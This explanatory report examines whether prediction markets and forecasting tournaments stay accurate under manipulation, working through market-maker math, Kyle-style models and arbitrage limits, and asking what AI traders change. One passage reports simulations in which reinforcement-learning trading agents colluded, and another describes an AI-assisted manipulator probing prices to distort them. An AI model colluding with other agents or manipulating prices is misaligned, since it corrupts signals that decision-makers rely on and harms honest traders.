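# Do prediction markets and forecasting tournaments stay reliable when capable AI agents take part?

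## How markets and forecasting tournaments turn beliefs into probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell claims about future events, such as who will win an election or whether inflation will pass 3%. A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people state probabilities for such events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Both combine facts that different people hold into one number, a process called information aggregation. The University of Iowa opened one of the first electronic prediction markets for the 1988 US presidential election. Companies and governments later ran their own, and in the past two years Kalshi and Polymarket have turned event trading into a mass business.

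Anyone who relies on such a number has reason to worry that someone is manipulating it. The usual reply is that other traders will correct a wrong price because they can profit by doing so. Economists developed this argument with human traders in mind, but AI traders, programs that form beliefs and place orders themselves, are now entering markets. Galanis (2026) notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* that Robinhood, a large US retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Whether wrong prices will still be corrected when such traders take part depends on how prices form and who gains by changing them.

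### Event contracts and order books

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on an interest-rate cut in March trades at $0.62. A buyer gains 38 cents if the cut happens and loses 62 cents if it does not, so she breaks even on average only if the chance of a cut is 62%. People therefore read the price as a probability. Someone who puts the chance at 70% should buy, while someone who puts it at 50% should buy the matching "No" contract for 38 cents. The two payments add up to the dollar that one of them will collect at settlement, when the exchange decides whether the cut happened.

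A market price can be read as a probability only approximately, and it gives more weight to the beliefs of people with more money. In the textbook case, each trader bets to maximise the long-run growth of her wealth, and buying and selling balance at a price equal to the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If a trader with $100 believes an event has an 80% chance and a trader with $300 believes it has a 40% chance, the price is 0.50 and each stakes $60. The richer trader's belief counts three times as much, which is good if she got rich by forecasting well, but less obviously good if her money came from somewhere else.

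Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose sellers offer 200 contracts at $0.63, another 500 at $0.65 and another 1,000 at $0.70. A trader who buys 700 contracts at once pays $451 for the first two lots, and the lowest remaining offer is $0.70. If the sellers had offered 50,000 contracts at $0.63, her order would not have moved the price. The cost of moving a contract's price therefore depends on the size of the standing offers near that price.

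### How much money is in these markets

Headline volume figures are a poor guide to that depth. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026), citing the tracker DeFi Rate, puts October 2026 volume at $98.15 billion on Kalshi and $14.77 billion on Polymarket's US exchange. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) warns that such totals are notional, meaning they measure potential payouts rather than the cash traders paid. A contract bought for one cent therefore adds a full dollar to the total.

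Trading volume is much larger than the amount of money at risk. *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026), which summarises a report by the venture investor a16z crypto, gives industry-wide figures for October of $123.6 billion in notional volume and $22.7 billion in cash paid. Open interest was $3.1 billion. Holloway and Hackett explain in *Charts* that open interest measures money still at risk in unsettled contracts, whereas volume counts the same dollar each time it changes hands.

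Much of the inflation comes from parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's volume on a record $3.01 billion Saturday in September 2026, though bettors staked just $4.1 million on them. The possible payouts came to more than $1.1 billion, or about $280 for each dollar staked. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, counts about $68 billion in volume involving parlays out of the roughly $142 billion Kalshi handled in the third quarter. Without parlays, Kalshi's volume over the 30 days to mid-November was $33.3 billion, and Polymarket's US exchange had $6.3 billion, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *How Novig became the third biggest prediction market site*.

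Combined monthly volume on the two platforms rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026 (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). Institutional trading on Kalshi rose from $0.6 billion in April to $26.3 billion in October 2026, according to company figures obtained by Chernikova (2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). But sports and combo contracts made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the month before her article, and financial and economic contracts made up less than 1%.

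Trading volume varies enormously between political contracts. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that traders put $2.7 billion through contracts on the 2026 midterm elections and $8.5 billion through those on the 2024 elections. By early November 2026, they had already traded over $3 billion on the 2028 presidential race, but only $470,483 on the 2028 races for Congress. Someone who wants to distort a price targets a single contract, which may have very little money in it even on a very large platform.

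### Automated market makers

A thinly traded contract may have no offers to trade against, and then it has no useful price. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded from 2011 to 2013. It had about 300 users a month and about 100 claims at a time, or roughly three users per claim, so a buyer could wait a long time for a seller.

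An automated market maker solves this by standing permanently on the other side of every trade. The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. It sets prices by a cost function:

C(q) = b log( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

Here qᵢ is the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold, the logarithm is the natural one, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after her trade and C before it. The price of outcome i, meaning the cost per share of the next tiny purchase, is

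pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

and the prices of all outcomes always add up to 1.

Take two outcomes, Yes and No, with b = 100 and no shares sold. Each price is 0.50, and C is 100 × log 2, or 69.3. A trader who wants to lift Yes to 0.90 must buy until exp(q/100) is nine times as large as the corresponding term for No, which is 1. That takes 100 × log 9, about 220 shares. C is then 100 × log 10, or 230.3, so she pays about 161, an average of 73 cents a share. Pushing further gets expensive quickly, as other purchases from the same starting point show:

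| Yes price moved from 0.50 to | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if Yes | Loss if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| 0.75 | 109.9 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 69.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 160.9 |
| 0.99 | 459.5 | 391.2 | 68.3 | 391.2 |

She cannot save money by splitting the order into small pieces, because the operator's revenue depends only on where the market starts and ends, as *LOPMM* (2026) shows. If the market opens with no shares sold, the operator's loss never exceeds b log n for n outcomes, or 69.3 in this example, according to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008). *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that this limit holds even against perfectly informed traders. The operator accepts the possible loss as a subsidy for information. Multiplying b by a thousand multiplies both the cost of moving prices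 and the possible subsidy by a thousand.

### Scoring rules and tournaments

The profit of 58.8 in the table equals 100 × log(0.90/0.50), and the loss of 160.9 comes from the same formula applied to No, whose price fell from 0.50 to 0.10. For a given outcome, the trader's result depends only on the market's probability before and after her trade. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each trader in such a market as receiving the score for her own forecast and paying the score of the trader before her.

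Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she truly believes. Tournaments commonly use one such rule, the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events chances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happens, her squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and her score is their mean, 0.163. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

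A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance minimizes her expected squared-error penalty by reporting 0.7. Her expected penalty is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 if she reports either 0.9 or 0.5. In general, the expected penalty for reporting r while believing p is (r − p)² plus an amount that her report does not affect. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so she would do better to exaggerate. Even a proper rule rewards honesty only in the expected score. If only the top-ranked entrant wins a prize, an extreme forecast can be a sensible gamble.

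A tournament organiser still has to combine many forecasts into one arithmetically. Suppose five entrants report 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.69 and their median is 0.65. Some organisers give more weight to entrants with good records. Others move the combined figure away from 0.5 because they assume each entrant holds only part of the evidence. Hanson and his co-authors call the choice among such methods the opinion pool problem, and discuss it alongside the thin market problem of ordinary exchanges. Hanson proposed market scoring rules as a solution to both problems in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), since they act as a simple scoring rule when one person takes part and as a market maker when many do. He added in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that, under these rules, groups cost the operator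 no more than individuals.

In a tournament without trading, no entrant can profit from somebody else's bad forecast. If the 0.95 forecast above is a lie, the entrant who forecast 0.65 gets the same score whether or not the false forecast raises the average. The organiser therefore has to protect the combined forecast by using the median instead of the mean, weighting the forecasts or screening entrants.

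### The self-correction argument

In the earlier market with b = 100, a manipulator might pay 161 to lift the price to 0.90 when the evidence supports a probability of 0.50. A trader who knows the true chance can then buy 220 No shares for about 59, which brings the price back to 0.50. Those shares pay 220 half the time, so she expects to gain about 51, and the manipulator expects to lose the same amount. If he pushes the price up again, he gives other traders another chance to profit at his expense.

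According to the self-correction argument, manipulation gives better-informed traders a chance to profit, and their trades restore the price. The argument is appealing partly because nobody has to catch the manipulator or even know he exists. About two dozen scholars relied on the same logic in *Science* in 2008, when they asked US regulators to make room for prediction markets. They wrote that profit and loss create "strong incentives to search for better information," a passage Recht (2026) quotes sceptically in *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market*. Hanson made a stronger claim in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*. He likened manipulators to noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the outcome, and expected a real-money market to become more accurate when traders know that rich interests want to manipulate it.

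The argument requires, among other things, that some trader has a more accurate estimate than the current price and knows it. This is difficult because traders also learn from prices. Galanis describes aggregation as a process in which each trader watches the price move and tries to infer what the others know. A trader who does that may mistake a manipulator's purchase for one based on new information.

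The better-informed trader must also have enough capital. If the manipulator posts a standing offer to buy a million contracts at 0.90, the people who disagree have to put up $100,000 to exhaust it. They must also be able to wait, because their money is tied up until settlement unless the price corrects sooner. Suppose a contract that settles in a year trades at 0.06 when the event's probability is 2%. Buying No at 0.94 then has an expected return of about 4%, with a small chance of losing the whole stake. If a safe bond also pays 4%, few people will make the trade, and the wrong price can last for months.

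The traders trying to correct a price must also make their mistakes independently of one another, so that the errors of a large group mostly cancel out. If many of the traders are programs that consult the same language model, they may all misjudge a question in the same direction, and their combined capital would then push the price further from the truth.

The last condition is that no trader can change the outcome or the ruling on it. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026) describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on the words the president would say, which he himself scrolled onto the screen. The newsletter treats this as a case of unequal information, and warns that honest traders may leave if they suspect they are betting against such a person. But the operator could in principle also have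 changed the text. A trader with that power need not fear losing money to others who correct a wrong price, because he can make the outcome match his bet.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Defenders and critics of these markets often misunderstand each other because they use "robust" in different senses. A market may be robust in that its prices stay accurate on average, across many contracts and days, despite attempts to distort them, or in that an interested party cannot move a particular price when it matters. Suppose 999 of 1,000 contracts are priced perfectly and the remaining one is off by 0.30 on the afternoon a committee consults it. The average error is only 0.0003, but the committee has read a badly wrong price.

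In an early exchange recorded in his *More on Prediction Market Manipulation*, the economist Michael Giberson welcomed deep-pocketed manipulators as good for markets, and his colleague Eric Zitzewitz replied under the title "Accuracy Isn't Everything". Giberson also mentions a candidate for Congress whose website urged visitors to show support by buying his shares on a play-money market. Visitors who did so would have been trading to help a campaign, a motive unrelated to the contract's payoff. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) derives the central theoretical result in the manipulators' favour, but that result concerns average accuracy. For a decision market, whose prices are supposed to guide a choice among options, resistance to pressure from traders with outside motives at the moment of decision matters more than a good yearly average.

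## The theory that manipulators make prices more accurate

Under LMSR, a manipulator's average loss depends on how far he moves the price from the truth. Suppose an event has probability f, the market price starts there, and he moves it to r. With b = 1, he expects to lose

L(f, r) = f log(f/r) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − r))

a formula that Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, use to measure the cost of a dishonest trade. For any other b, multiply by b. With f = 0.50, r = 0.90 and b = 100, the formula gives the loss of about 51 from the earlier example.

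Small distortions cost the manipulator far less, because the loss from a small push grows with the square of its size. Pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.60 loses about $2 on average, while pushing it to 0.55 loses only 50 cents. The reward for correcting the price shrinks just as fast, so few people will spend an afternoon checking whether 0.55 should be 0.50 for an expected gain of 50 cents.

This calculation also assumes that someone knows the right price. Hanson and other defenders of prediction markets go further and argue that manipulators' losses pay people to find it. Their argument builds on the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading.

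### Kyle's model

Everyone in this model starts from the same estimate p₀ of a contract's value v, with variance S. An informed trader then learns v exactly and buys x contracts (a negative x is a sale). Noise traders together buy a random quantity z, with mean zero and standard deviation u. Both v and z are normally distributed. Market makers see only the total order, x + z, and set the price at the expected value of v given that total. For an event contract, v can stand for the event's probability given the best available evidence.

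Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ for each contract of net buying. If the informed trader buys x contracts, she expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, since the noise averages zero. Her expected profit is x(v − p₀ − λx), which is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). Buying more would reduce her profit because each additional contract raises the price she pays for all of them.

The market makers know that she trades this way, so they can work out how much the total order reveals about v. The best λ is the covariance of v with the total order, divided by the variance of the total order:

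λ = (S/2λ) / (S/4λ² + u²)

The only positive solution is λ = √S/(2u). Substituting it into the earlier expressions gives an average profit of u√S/2 for the informed trader. The uncertainty about v that remains after trading is S/2, whatever the value of u.

Take p₀ = 0.50 and S = 0.04, so that v typically lies about 0.20 from the starting estimate, and compare two levels of noise:

| | u = 10 | u = 20 |
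|---|---|---|
| Price rise per contract bought | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Informed purchase if v = 0.70 | 10 | 20 |
| Average price if v = 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Informed trader's average profit | 1 | 2 |
| Remaining variance | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the amount of noise trading doubles, the informed trader trades twice as much because the extra noise hides her better. Her profit doubles, but her larger trades offset the extra noise, so the price is exactly as accurate as before. A manipulator who acts like a noise trader therefore neither helps nor harms accuracy if the amount of information in the market is fixed. Accuracy can improve only if his presence leads more people to become informed.

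### How manipulators could pay for information

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator to a Kyle-style market. The manipulator has a target price and dislikes any gap between it and the actual price, and this dislike grows with the square of the gap. The other traders do not know the target. In this model, the average target does not affect prices, and a wider spread of possible targets can make prices more accurate on average.

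The manipulator's average target doesn't affect the price because the market makers expect it. If they know that an oil company tends to buy 10 contracts on a climate question, they subtract 10 from the total order before drawing any conclusion. Only the unpredictable part of the company's trading is left. It works like noise, making it more profitable to be informed, so more people pay to become informed.

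When Kyle's model is extended to several informed traders, more noise trading (a larger u) can make prices more accurate by attracting more of them. If N people know v and compete, each expects to earn u√S/(√N(N + 1)), and the remaining variance is S/(N + 1). Suppose that S = 0.04 and finding out v costs 0.50. With u = 10, one informed trader would earn 1.00 but two would earn only 0.47 each, so one person pays the cost and the remaining variance is 0.02. With u = 20, three would earn 0.58 each but four would earn only 0.40 each, so three people pay the cost and the remaining variance falls by half to 0.01.

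The manipulator has to trade heavily to have this effect. Independent variances add, so raising u from 10 to 20 requires purchases with a standard deviation of about 17, more than that of all the ordinary noise traders together. Finding out v must also cost less than a trader can expect to earn from knowing it. If it costs 3, nobody pays at either noise level, and the manipulator's trading doesn't make the price more accurate.

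On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that a manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's actions are held constant, but that the possibility of a manipulator makes the price more accurate on average, across everything he might have wanted and everything others might have known. Hanson adds that this "isn't an absolute guarantee", since the theory makes assumptions. The abstract of *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an early draft circulated five years before publication, states one of these assumptions, that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit.

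A more fragile assumption is that the other traders judge the manipulator's average direction correctly. In the example with u = 10, if the market makers expect no push but a manipulator buys 10 contracts, the price rises by 0.10. If an informed trader doesn't notice him, she trades as before and the whole error stays in the price. If she does notice, her most profitable response is to buy five fewer contracts, which removes only half the error, because going further would lower the price at which she sells. Competition or more rounds of trading could remove the rest.

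Wrongly suspecting manipulation causes an equal error in the opposite direction. If the market makers expect a purchase of 10 that never comes, they read an ordinary day's trading as bad news and set the price 0.10 too low. Traders can learn a campaign's habits over many elections, but they have no past behavior to learn from when a manipulator appears for the first time.

### Putting scattered facts together

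In Kyle's model, the informed trader has all the relevant information. More often, several people each have part of it, and the price has to combine what they know. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) identified the contracts for which this is guaranteed to happen.

He illustrates the obstacle with a four-state example that amounts to tossing two coins. Each of two traders sees one coin, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whichever side she sees, each trader puts the chance of a match at 50%. At a price of $0.50 neither wants to trade, so neither reveals what she saw, although their combined information would show whether the coins match.

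If the contract instead pays only when both coins show heads, the starting price is 0.25. A trader who sees tails knows the contract is worthless and sells, while a trader who sees heads puts the chance of a payout at 50% and buys. From either trade, the other trader can infer how the coin she didn't see landed.

Ostrovsky calls the both-heads contract separable and the matching-coins contract non-separable. A contract is non-separable if, for some starting beliefs and some price, every trader's expected value for the contract equals that price whatever she has learned, even though the contract's true value differs from it in at least one possible case. All other contracts are separable, including those that pay in exactly one state of the world and those whose value is the sum of the traders' signals.

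His main theorem concerns equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader could expect to gain by changing only her own. In every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract converges to the value the traders would calculate if they pooled all their information. This holds in a Kyle-style market with noise traders and under market scoring rules such as LMSR with any starting price. For a non-separable contract, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium in which the price never converges to that value.

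The proof for scoring rules uses a hypothetical outsider who knows everyone's strategies and watches every trade. Her beliefs must eventually settle down, by the martingale convergence theorem. Suppose they settled while she was still unsure of the contract's value. Separability would then guarantee that some trader could expect a profit from moving the price, and that this profit would not shrink to zero over time. That trader would be repeatedly passing up that profit, which contradicts the premise that she maximises profit.

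Bluffing can therefore delay the right price but cannot prevent it. Traders can be expected to bluff sometimes. Chakraborty's *Informed Manipulation* finds that informed traders manipulate in every equilibrium when the market is unsure whether an insider exists and many rounds of trading remain. They take losses early and add noise to the price. Ostrovsky's theorem concerns the limit as trading approaches its close, with infinitely many rounds at one half, three quarters, seven eighths of the trading period, and so on. It does not bound the error halfway through, when somebody may be reading the price.

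The theorem also assumes that traders start from the same beliefs about which states of the world are likely, care only about average profit, and correctly understand how everyone else trades. Ostrovsky notes that aggregation might fail if the largest permitted trades became tiny compared with the noise. Most importantly, the informed traders in his model want only trading profit. The theorem therefore covers someone who bluffs today to buy cheaply tomorrow, but not a company that benefits from the price itself.

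Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that separability does not hold up under small changes in what traders privately know. They therefore let traders buy additional signals in every period. As the price of a signal falls, nearly all contracts come to aggregate information, whatever the traders knew at the start, and each contract does so suddenly rather than gradually. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) find that even a separable contract can fail to aggregate information if some traders hold imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision. The operator's starting price can then influence the final price.

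### When the manipulator also knows something

A commenter on Hanson's blog post asked how a genuine insider could prove that she is not a manipulator posing as one. Chen and colleagues explain how she could do so and identify the conditions under which it is impossible.

In one example, a health agency runs an LMSR market on whether flu will be widespread and uses the final price to decide how much vaccine to order. Alice works for a vaccine maker. She trades first and has an outside stake, a payment that rises with the final price. Bob trades after her and cares only about his trading profit. Each has a private signal, high or low, about the coming season.

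In the worked example, b is 1 and the outside payment equals the final price. Alice believes the chance is 64% after a high signal and 54% after a low one. Suppose she has the low signal but moves the price to 0.64. By the formula for L, this costs her about 0.021 in the market. If Bob believes her, the final price is 0.10 higher on average, so the lie earns her almost five times what it costs. Bob can foresee this, so he will not assume that a price of 0.64 means Alice has the high signal.

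Traders stay truthful when lying would lose them more in the market than it would earn them outside it. In this example, the operator could raise b to 5, which would increase the cost of the lie to 0.105. To do this, the operator must accept a larger possible subsidy and have some idea of how big Alice's stake is.

Even with b = 1, Bob can still learn Alice's signal from her trade. If Alice had the low signal, she would be willing to push the price up to 0.747, but no further, to convince Bob that she had the high one. An Alice with the high signal can therefore prove it by trading up to 0.747. That price is above her own estimate of 0.64 and reduces her expected trading profit by about 0.028, but Bob believes her because an Alice with the low signal would gain nothing by going that far. He then sets the correct final price. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because traders with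 different information act differently. Chen and colleagues compare it to Michael Spence's account of job seekers who prove their ability by acquiring costly education.

The final price is right, but Alice deliberately makes the price wrong between her trade and Bob's. An official who looked at the market before Bob traded would see 0.747, a price that Alice's evidence doesn't support.

Costly proof works only if Alice is willing to push the price at least as far with a high signal as with a low one. This always holds when her signal and Bob's are independent, because she would gain the same amount from being believed in either case, but a high price costs her less if she thinks the event more likely. Correlated signals can reverse this. In a second example, if Alice has the low signal, she knows that Bob almost certainly has the high one, so a convincing lie would raise the final price enormously.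 In the extreme case, she would push the price to 0.63 with the low signal but hardly move it above zero with the high one. An honest Alice therefore can't prove she has the high signal by pushing the price further than a liar would, and some information is lost in every equilibrium.

Information can be lost even where costly proof is available, because there may also be pooling equilibria, in which traders with different information sometimes or always make the same trade. At worst, Alice moves the price to the same number whatever she knows, and Bob learns nothing from her. Chen and colleagues argue that the separating outcomes are more natural, partly because Alice earns more in them under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that it is hard to predict which outcome real traders would reach.

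Everything so far depends on Bob knowing that Alice has a stake. Suppose he knows only that she might have one. If Alice has the high signal and no stake, she has no reason to overpay, so she moves the price to 0.64. If she has the low signal and a large enough stake, she also moves it to 0.64. Chen and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which Bob can always tell these two cases apart. This holds however small the chance of a stake is, even if everyone knows the exact probability.

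Uncertainty about the manipulator thus helps accuracy in Hanson and Oprea's model and harms it in this one. The models differ in who holds the information. Hanson describes manipulators as people whose trades are unrelated to the contract's value, so their losses reward others who know more. Alice holds evidence that nobody else has, and Bob can't learn all of it from her trade because he suspects her motives. The model gives him no way to make up the loss through his own research. Hanson's argument fits a rich outsider pushing a well-studied election contract, but it fits badly where the people who know most about a question also gain from the answer, as with a drug trial or a company's sales.

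### Slow correction and manipulated settlement

Kyle's market makers and Ostrovsky's traders draw the right conclusions from every trade. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) instead models traders who begin with different beliefs, dislike risk and may learn from the price itself. Suppose a trader who thought an event had a 50% chance sees the price rise to 0.60 without explanation and revises her estimate to 53%. She will now sell only while the price is above 0.53, so part of the manipulator's price increase remains. In the model, the price falls back quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches its old level. Markets are harder to move when they have more traders and when those traders can learn less from the price.

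Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulate an election market with one very rich trader whose view is biased. The distortion is proportional to his share of the market's capital multiplied by the size of his error. In the wealth-weighted average described earlier, a trader with 20% of the money who overrates a candidate by 0.30 would raise the price by 0.06. Smart and colleagues find that the other traders gradually reduce the distortion, but more slowly if they follow the price or stick to old opinions. After two rounds, a simulated trader's original view has a weight of 9% if she gives her previous view 30% weight in each round, and 81% if she gives it 90%. The correction relies on the convenient assumption that every trader receives a new and fairly accurate signal of the truth in each round at no cost.

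In another group of models, the manipulator can change what the contract pays. In Chakraborty and Das's *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), two players trade on a vote and then take part in it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies contracts on whether an asset such as Bitcoin will end a short period above a set price. The manipulator buys the contract, then buys the asset itself just before settlement.

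Dai and colleagues present their result for such contracts as the opposite of Hanson and Oprea's. The manipulator's late purchases carry no information, so other dealers in the asset treat every late purchase as less informative, including those of a trader who knows something. The asset's price then becomes less informative, even though the dealers are willing to trade more because they fear informed traders less. In Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi's 1992 model of the same tactic, manipulation left prices as informative as before, much as extra noise does in Kyle's model.

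### What capable AI traders change

AI strengthens the theory most where information is expensive. In the Kyle example with u = 10, cutting the cost of learning v from 0.50 to 0.10 raises the number of informed traders from one to six and lowers the remaining variance from 0.020 to about 0.006. A manipulator who doubles the noise achieves a smaller improvement. Galanis and Mikhalishchev's result also supports this, since almost every contract aggregates information when signals are cheap. AI also makes small distortions worth correcting, because a program that can check a price for two cents can pursue an expected gain of 50 cents that wouldn't justify an afternoon of a person's time.

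The six traders reduce the remaining variance only if they compete and learn the truth. If they coordinated perfectly, they would trade as a single informed trader does, and the variance would go back up to 0.020. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues in which speculators trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, did collude. Six programs that shared a mistaken signal would not make the price more accurate either.

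Ostrovsky's theorem guarantees accurate prices only after many rounds of trading. AI traders that respond in seconds can fit far more rounds into the time before a decision, provided they have the capital to keep trading. The theorem also assumes that traders start with the same beliefs. AI traders may come closer to this if they run on similar models, though that also makes them more likely to share errors. The assumption that traders correctly interpret one another's moves is harder to meet. When Galanis tested AI traders on separable contracts, they did this in simple cases but failed in the hardest ones.

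AI weakens the assumption that others can predict a manipulator's average direction. Market makers estimate that direction from past behaviour, and they have little to study when the traders are new and their owners can change their instructions quickly. A capable manipulator can also test how prices respond and then push the price in whichever direction others least expect. Market makers can use AI to look for manipulators, but in Kyle's model even an informed trader who spots the push reverses only half of it in one round.

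AI traders may not behave like the noise traders in Kyle's model, whose orders average out to zero and are unrelated to the contract's value. Thousands of programs reacting to the same misleading headline would in effect place one large order in one direction. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2017) shows that a one-period version of Kyle's model still has a unique linear equilibrium when noise is correlated with value or with traders' signals. But participants in that model know the correlations. In a market with AI traders, they would first have to discover them, and a new release of a popular AI model could change them.

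Programs that look up the market price before forming a forecast create the problem that Rasooly and Rozzi describe. If a program treats a manipulated price as evidence, its forecast moves toward that price, and it has less reason to trade against the manipulation. A developer can avoid this by having the program make its forecast before it sees the price, but then the forecast can't use the price, which often contains information the program lacks.

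The most serious weakness is that traders' stakes may be hidden. Alice can prove her honesty only because Bob knows who she is and what she stands to gain. An AI agent can trade for anyone, and one sponsor can run many agents under different accounts, so other traders may not know whether a well-informed order comes from someone with a stake. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case, a large enough stake stops others from reliably telling honest trades from dishonest ones. An exchange could require agents to disclose who funds them and what that person gains from the price. In Chen and colleagues' model, disclosure would give an honest insider a way to be believed, but in Hanson and Oprea's model, it would remove some of the uncertainty that rewards informed traders.

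## Limits on arbitrage: capital, time and the cost of information

A trader who knows the right price, and even knows that a manipulator caused the wrong one, may still not trade to correct it. Correcting a price ties up money, sometimes for years, and finding the right price takes work that other traders can copy. AI lowers the cost of the analysis, but traders still need capital and still have to wait for the market to resolve.

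### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract trades at 0.90, its true probability is 95%, and it settles in two years. A buyer would pay 90 cents for something worth 95 cents on average, an expected return of 5.6%. At 4% annual interest, the same money would earn 8.2% over two years with no risk. Traders who know the true probability would therefore leave the contract alone.

She would buy only below 0.95/1.04², or about 0.878. Someone who thinks the price is too high would buy No, which is worth 5 cents, and to beat the interest he must pay less than 4.6 cents for it. Nobody therefore has a reason to trade while the Yes price is between 0.878 and 0.954. A manipulator can push the price down by seven cents without meeting any opposition, but he can push it up by less than half a cent, because betting against a likely event ties up very little money. For unlikely events the pattern reverses,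 so waiting costs pull prices toward 0.50. The economist Werner Antweiler worked out this asymmetry in 2012, according to Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

A long-dated price therefore needs adjusting before anyone reads it as a probability. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) treats the price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Its example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which No traded at around 0.96 for months. Read literally, that price implied a 4% chance that he would return, but a buyer of No at that price would have earned only about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year.

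Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began paying 4.05% in October 2024, and its help page lists a variable rate of 3.50%. Polymarket pays 4% on selected long-dated contracts. If the buyer in the example earns 4% a year and the price stays near 0.90, she collects about 7 cents in interest on top of her expected gain of 5 cents. Her expected return rises to 13.7%, well above what she would earn at the bank.

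A trader who expects to make 10% a year elsewhere needs a 21% return on a two-year position to match it. The platforms pay interest on a position's current market value, as Maresca points out, so a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 and sees the price fall to $0.25 earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she paid. A manipulator who pushes the price further from the truth therefore reduces the interest earned by the people betting against him.

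Maresca tested the policy in simulated markets where language models did the trading. The contracts settled after either four days or two years, with or without interest, and the traders always received the same information. The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error, far less than the roughly 6 points that Antweiler's model predicts. Interest removed about 83% of the added error. It had a larger effect on participation, since traders put 17% of their wealth into the two-year market without interest and 62% with it. No trader in the simulation was trying to distort the price, so the small error is little evidence of what would happen if one did. Without interest, the market has much less money committed against a manipulator.

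Cheap AI analysis may make traders even less willing to tie up money in slow contracts. A program that can find a wrong price in a two-year policy contract can also find wrong prices in sports contracts that settle tonight, and the trader can reuse that money tomorrow. The better those short-term opportunities are, the higher the return a slow contract must offer to compete. Letting traders get their money out early would help more than cheaper analysis. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, find that inconsistent prices on Polymarket are much rarer where traders can convert the offsetting positions into cash before settlement.

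### Trading with other people's money

A trader willing to wait for a wrong price to correct may still have impatient backers. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, observe that a few specialists do most arbitrage, largely with money from clients who can't judge the trades and so judge the specialists by recent results. When a wrong price gets worse, the specialists betting against it lose money and their clients withdraw funds, just as the trade becomes more attractive.

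In their numerical example, an asset is worth 1 and its price is certain to return there eventually. Pessimistic traders alone would set the price at 0.70, but specialists invest their entire capital of 0.20 and raise the price to 0.90. The pessimism then deepens, and without the specialists the price would be 0.60. With their original 0.20 they could hold it at 0.80, but losses and withdrawals have cut their capital to 0.164, so the price falls to 0.764. The specialists end up owning less of the asset than before, even though it is cheaper.

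Most of the damage in this example comes from the trading losses. Even if clients withdrew nothing, the price would fall to 0.771. The fear of losses also makes the specialists buy less at first. If they see a 50% chance that the pessimism will deepen, they keep some cash back, and the initial price is 0.874 instead of 0.90.

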